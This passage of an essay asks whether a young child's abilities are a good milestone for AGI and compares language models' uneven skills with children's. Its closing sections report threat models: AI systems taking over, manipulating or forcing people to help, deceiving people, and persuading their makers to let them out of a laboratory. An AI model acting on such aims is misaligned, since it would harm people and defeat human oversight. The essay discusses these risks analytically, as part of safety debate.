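A tester could check for the missing ability directly. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for what a child can do with a little help but not yet alone. Making a hook is in this zone for most four-year-olds, who rarely think of it themselves but can do it after watching an adult once. A tester could give a machine problems slightly beyond its abilities, help it, take the help away, and return a month later with harder problems. If the machine kept improving for a year or two without being redesigned, its childlike abilities would be much better evidence of general intelligence than a single high score.

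### The child's range as a first milestone

On the third reading, the child's range is a stage for a machine to reach before adult skills. This would be natural if machines developed in the same order as people, and for a while language models could give that impression. Demski describes GPT-1, from 2018, as writing at roughly an elementary school level, GPT-2 at a middle school level, GPT-3 at a high school level, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, but in every subject at once.

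His list starts at elementary school, but none of these models had first learned what children know by then, such as how to get dressed or find a lost shoe. Even in school subjects, the models did not always master easier material first. Demski notes that GPT-4 did very well on the math section of the SAT but still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic. Since then, AI has proved famous conjectures, while the models that researchers tested in simulated homes failed to tidy most of the bedroom.

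A jagged profile like this refutes the claim that machines must acquire a child's abilities before an adult's, but it doesn't rule out a machine that does. Bieger and colleagues made their prediction about AGI, and they could reply that a language model isn't one. Byrnes expects AGI to come from an entirely different kind of AI. If he is right, the machine that qualifies might begin like a baby, and we could infer little about it from today's models. This reply is fair, but it makes the milestone a prediction about a machine that nobody has built.

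Peng and colleagues could still defend the order as advice, because they recommend it as well as describe it. They compare general abilities to an operating system that lets an agent carry knowledge from one field to another, and they worry that specializing too early produces isolated skills that don't help each other. This worry is reasonable. An engineer who wants a household robot would do well to start with a child's chores. But someone who wants help with mathematics doesn't need to start there, and most of the money has gone into models for screen-based work.

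AI's achievements in mathematics may also be weaker evidence of generality than they seem. Benson-Tilsen says that when a language model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that the model is more intelligent than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they thought. On this view, a machine that proves theorems before it can tidy a room has found a way to prove them without general intelligence, rather than skipped ahead to adult intelligence.

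A young child's abilities may even be the last that machines match. Yampolskiy quotes Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, flooded first. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills. The peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people, which are much of what a young child is good at. If this picture is right, the child's abilities are useful for checking whether a machine still has large gaps, but not as an early sign of progress.

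### What the yardstick says about danger

A child's range matters less for judging how dangerous a machine is. Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world in the same sort of way that humanity does. People figure out how to figure things out, use those methods to learn a great deal, and then use what they learned to build powerful things. A four-year-old has hardly started this process, although the adults who built power stations were once four-year-olds too.

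Benson-Tilsen adds that AI could transform the world without being AGI in this sense. He gives the example of a fairly narrow system that only searches for ways to build things atom by atom. Such a system might not be able to solve any of the girl's 100 problems, but he thinks it could threaten everyone's existence, though it could also help to save us. Yampolskiy says more generally that AI only has to be better than humans in a few strategically important areas to be dangerous.

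One of those areas could be AI research itself. Demski argued that language models may keep some basic limitations compared with humans and still be good enough to speed up that research. Better systems would later acquire the missing abilities. Benson-Tilsen doubted this because he thought systems that aren't very creative couldn't do much creative science. Both agreed at the time that language models did badly on new and creative problems. Recent proofs by AI have made that view hard to maintain in mathematics. Demski's scenario therefore looks more plausible now, though proving a theorem is different from thinking of a new kind of AI.

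A machine's failures at everyday physical problems may reduce the danger that it would kill everyone. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone to replace AGI, which would be reached when a population of AI systems could keep running and copying itself if every human suddenly died. The population would have to use robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz and make chips. This is work for electricians and miners, but like a child's chores, it involves constant small surprises. As long as AI systems depend on people for such work, one that aimed to keep running would have a reason not to kill everyone.

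This reassurance is limited, because Cotra thinks AI systems could take over while people still did the essential physical work, and could manipulate or force people to help. She also thought a self-sufficient population of AI systems was more likely than not within ten years.

Passing a child's tests doesn't make a machine safe. Common sense makes an AI more dangerous if it is trying to harm you. Byrnes compares this to mobsters trying to kill you, who would be less of a threat if they all had dementia. Social abilities can also be used for bad ends. For example, a child who understands that other people can have false beliefs can try to deceive them.

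Bieger and colleagues were more hopeful because they expected to raise the machine from infancy. They thought an AGI with no experience couldn't persuade people to let it out of a laboratory, and that its makers could teach it the value of relationships, watch it develop, and stop if they became uncomfortable. They also thought a harmless AGI would need more than one step to become catastrophic, which would leave time to intervene.

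Even if this would work, developers have done things in nearly the opposite order. Bieger and colleagues warned that once a system could both read and use the internet, it could acquire vast amounts of knowledge, and they wanted to prevent such sudden growth. Language models get much of the internet's text at the start of training, before developers try to teach them how to behave.
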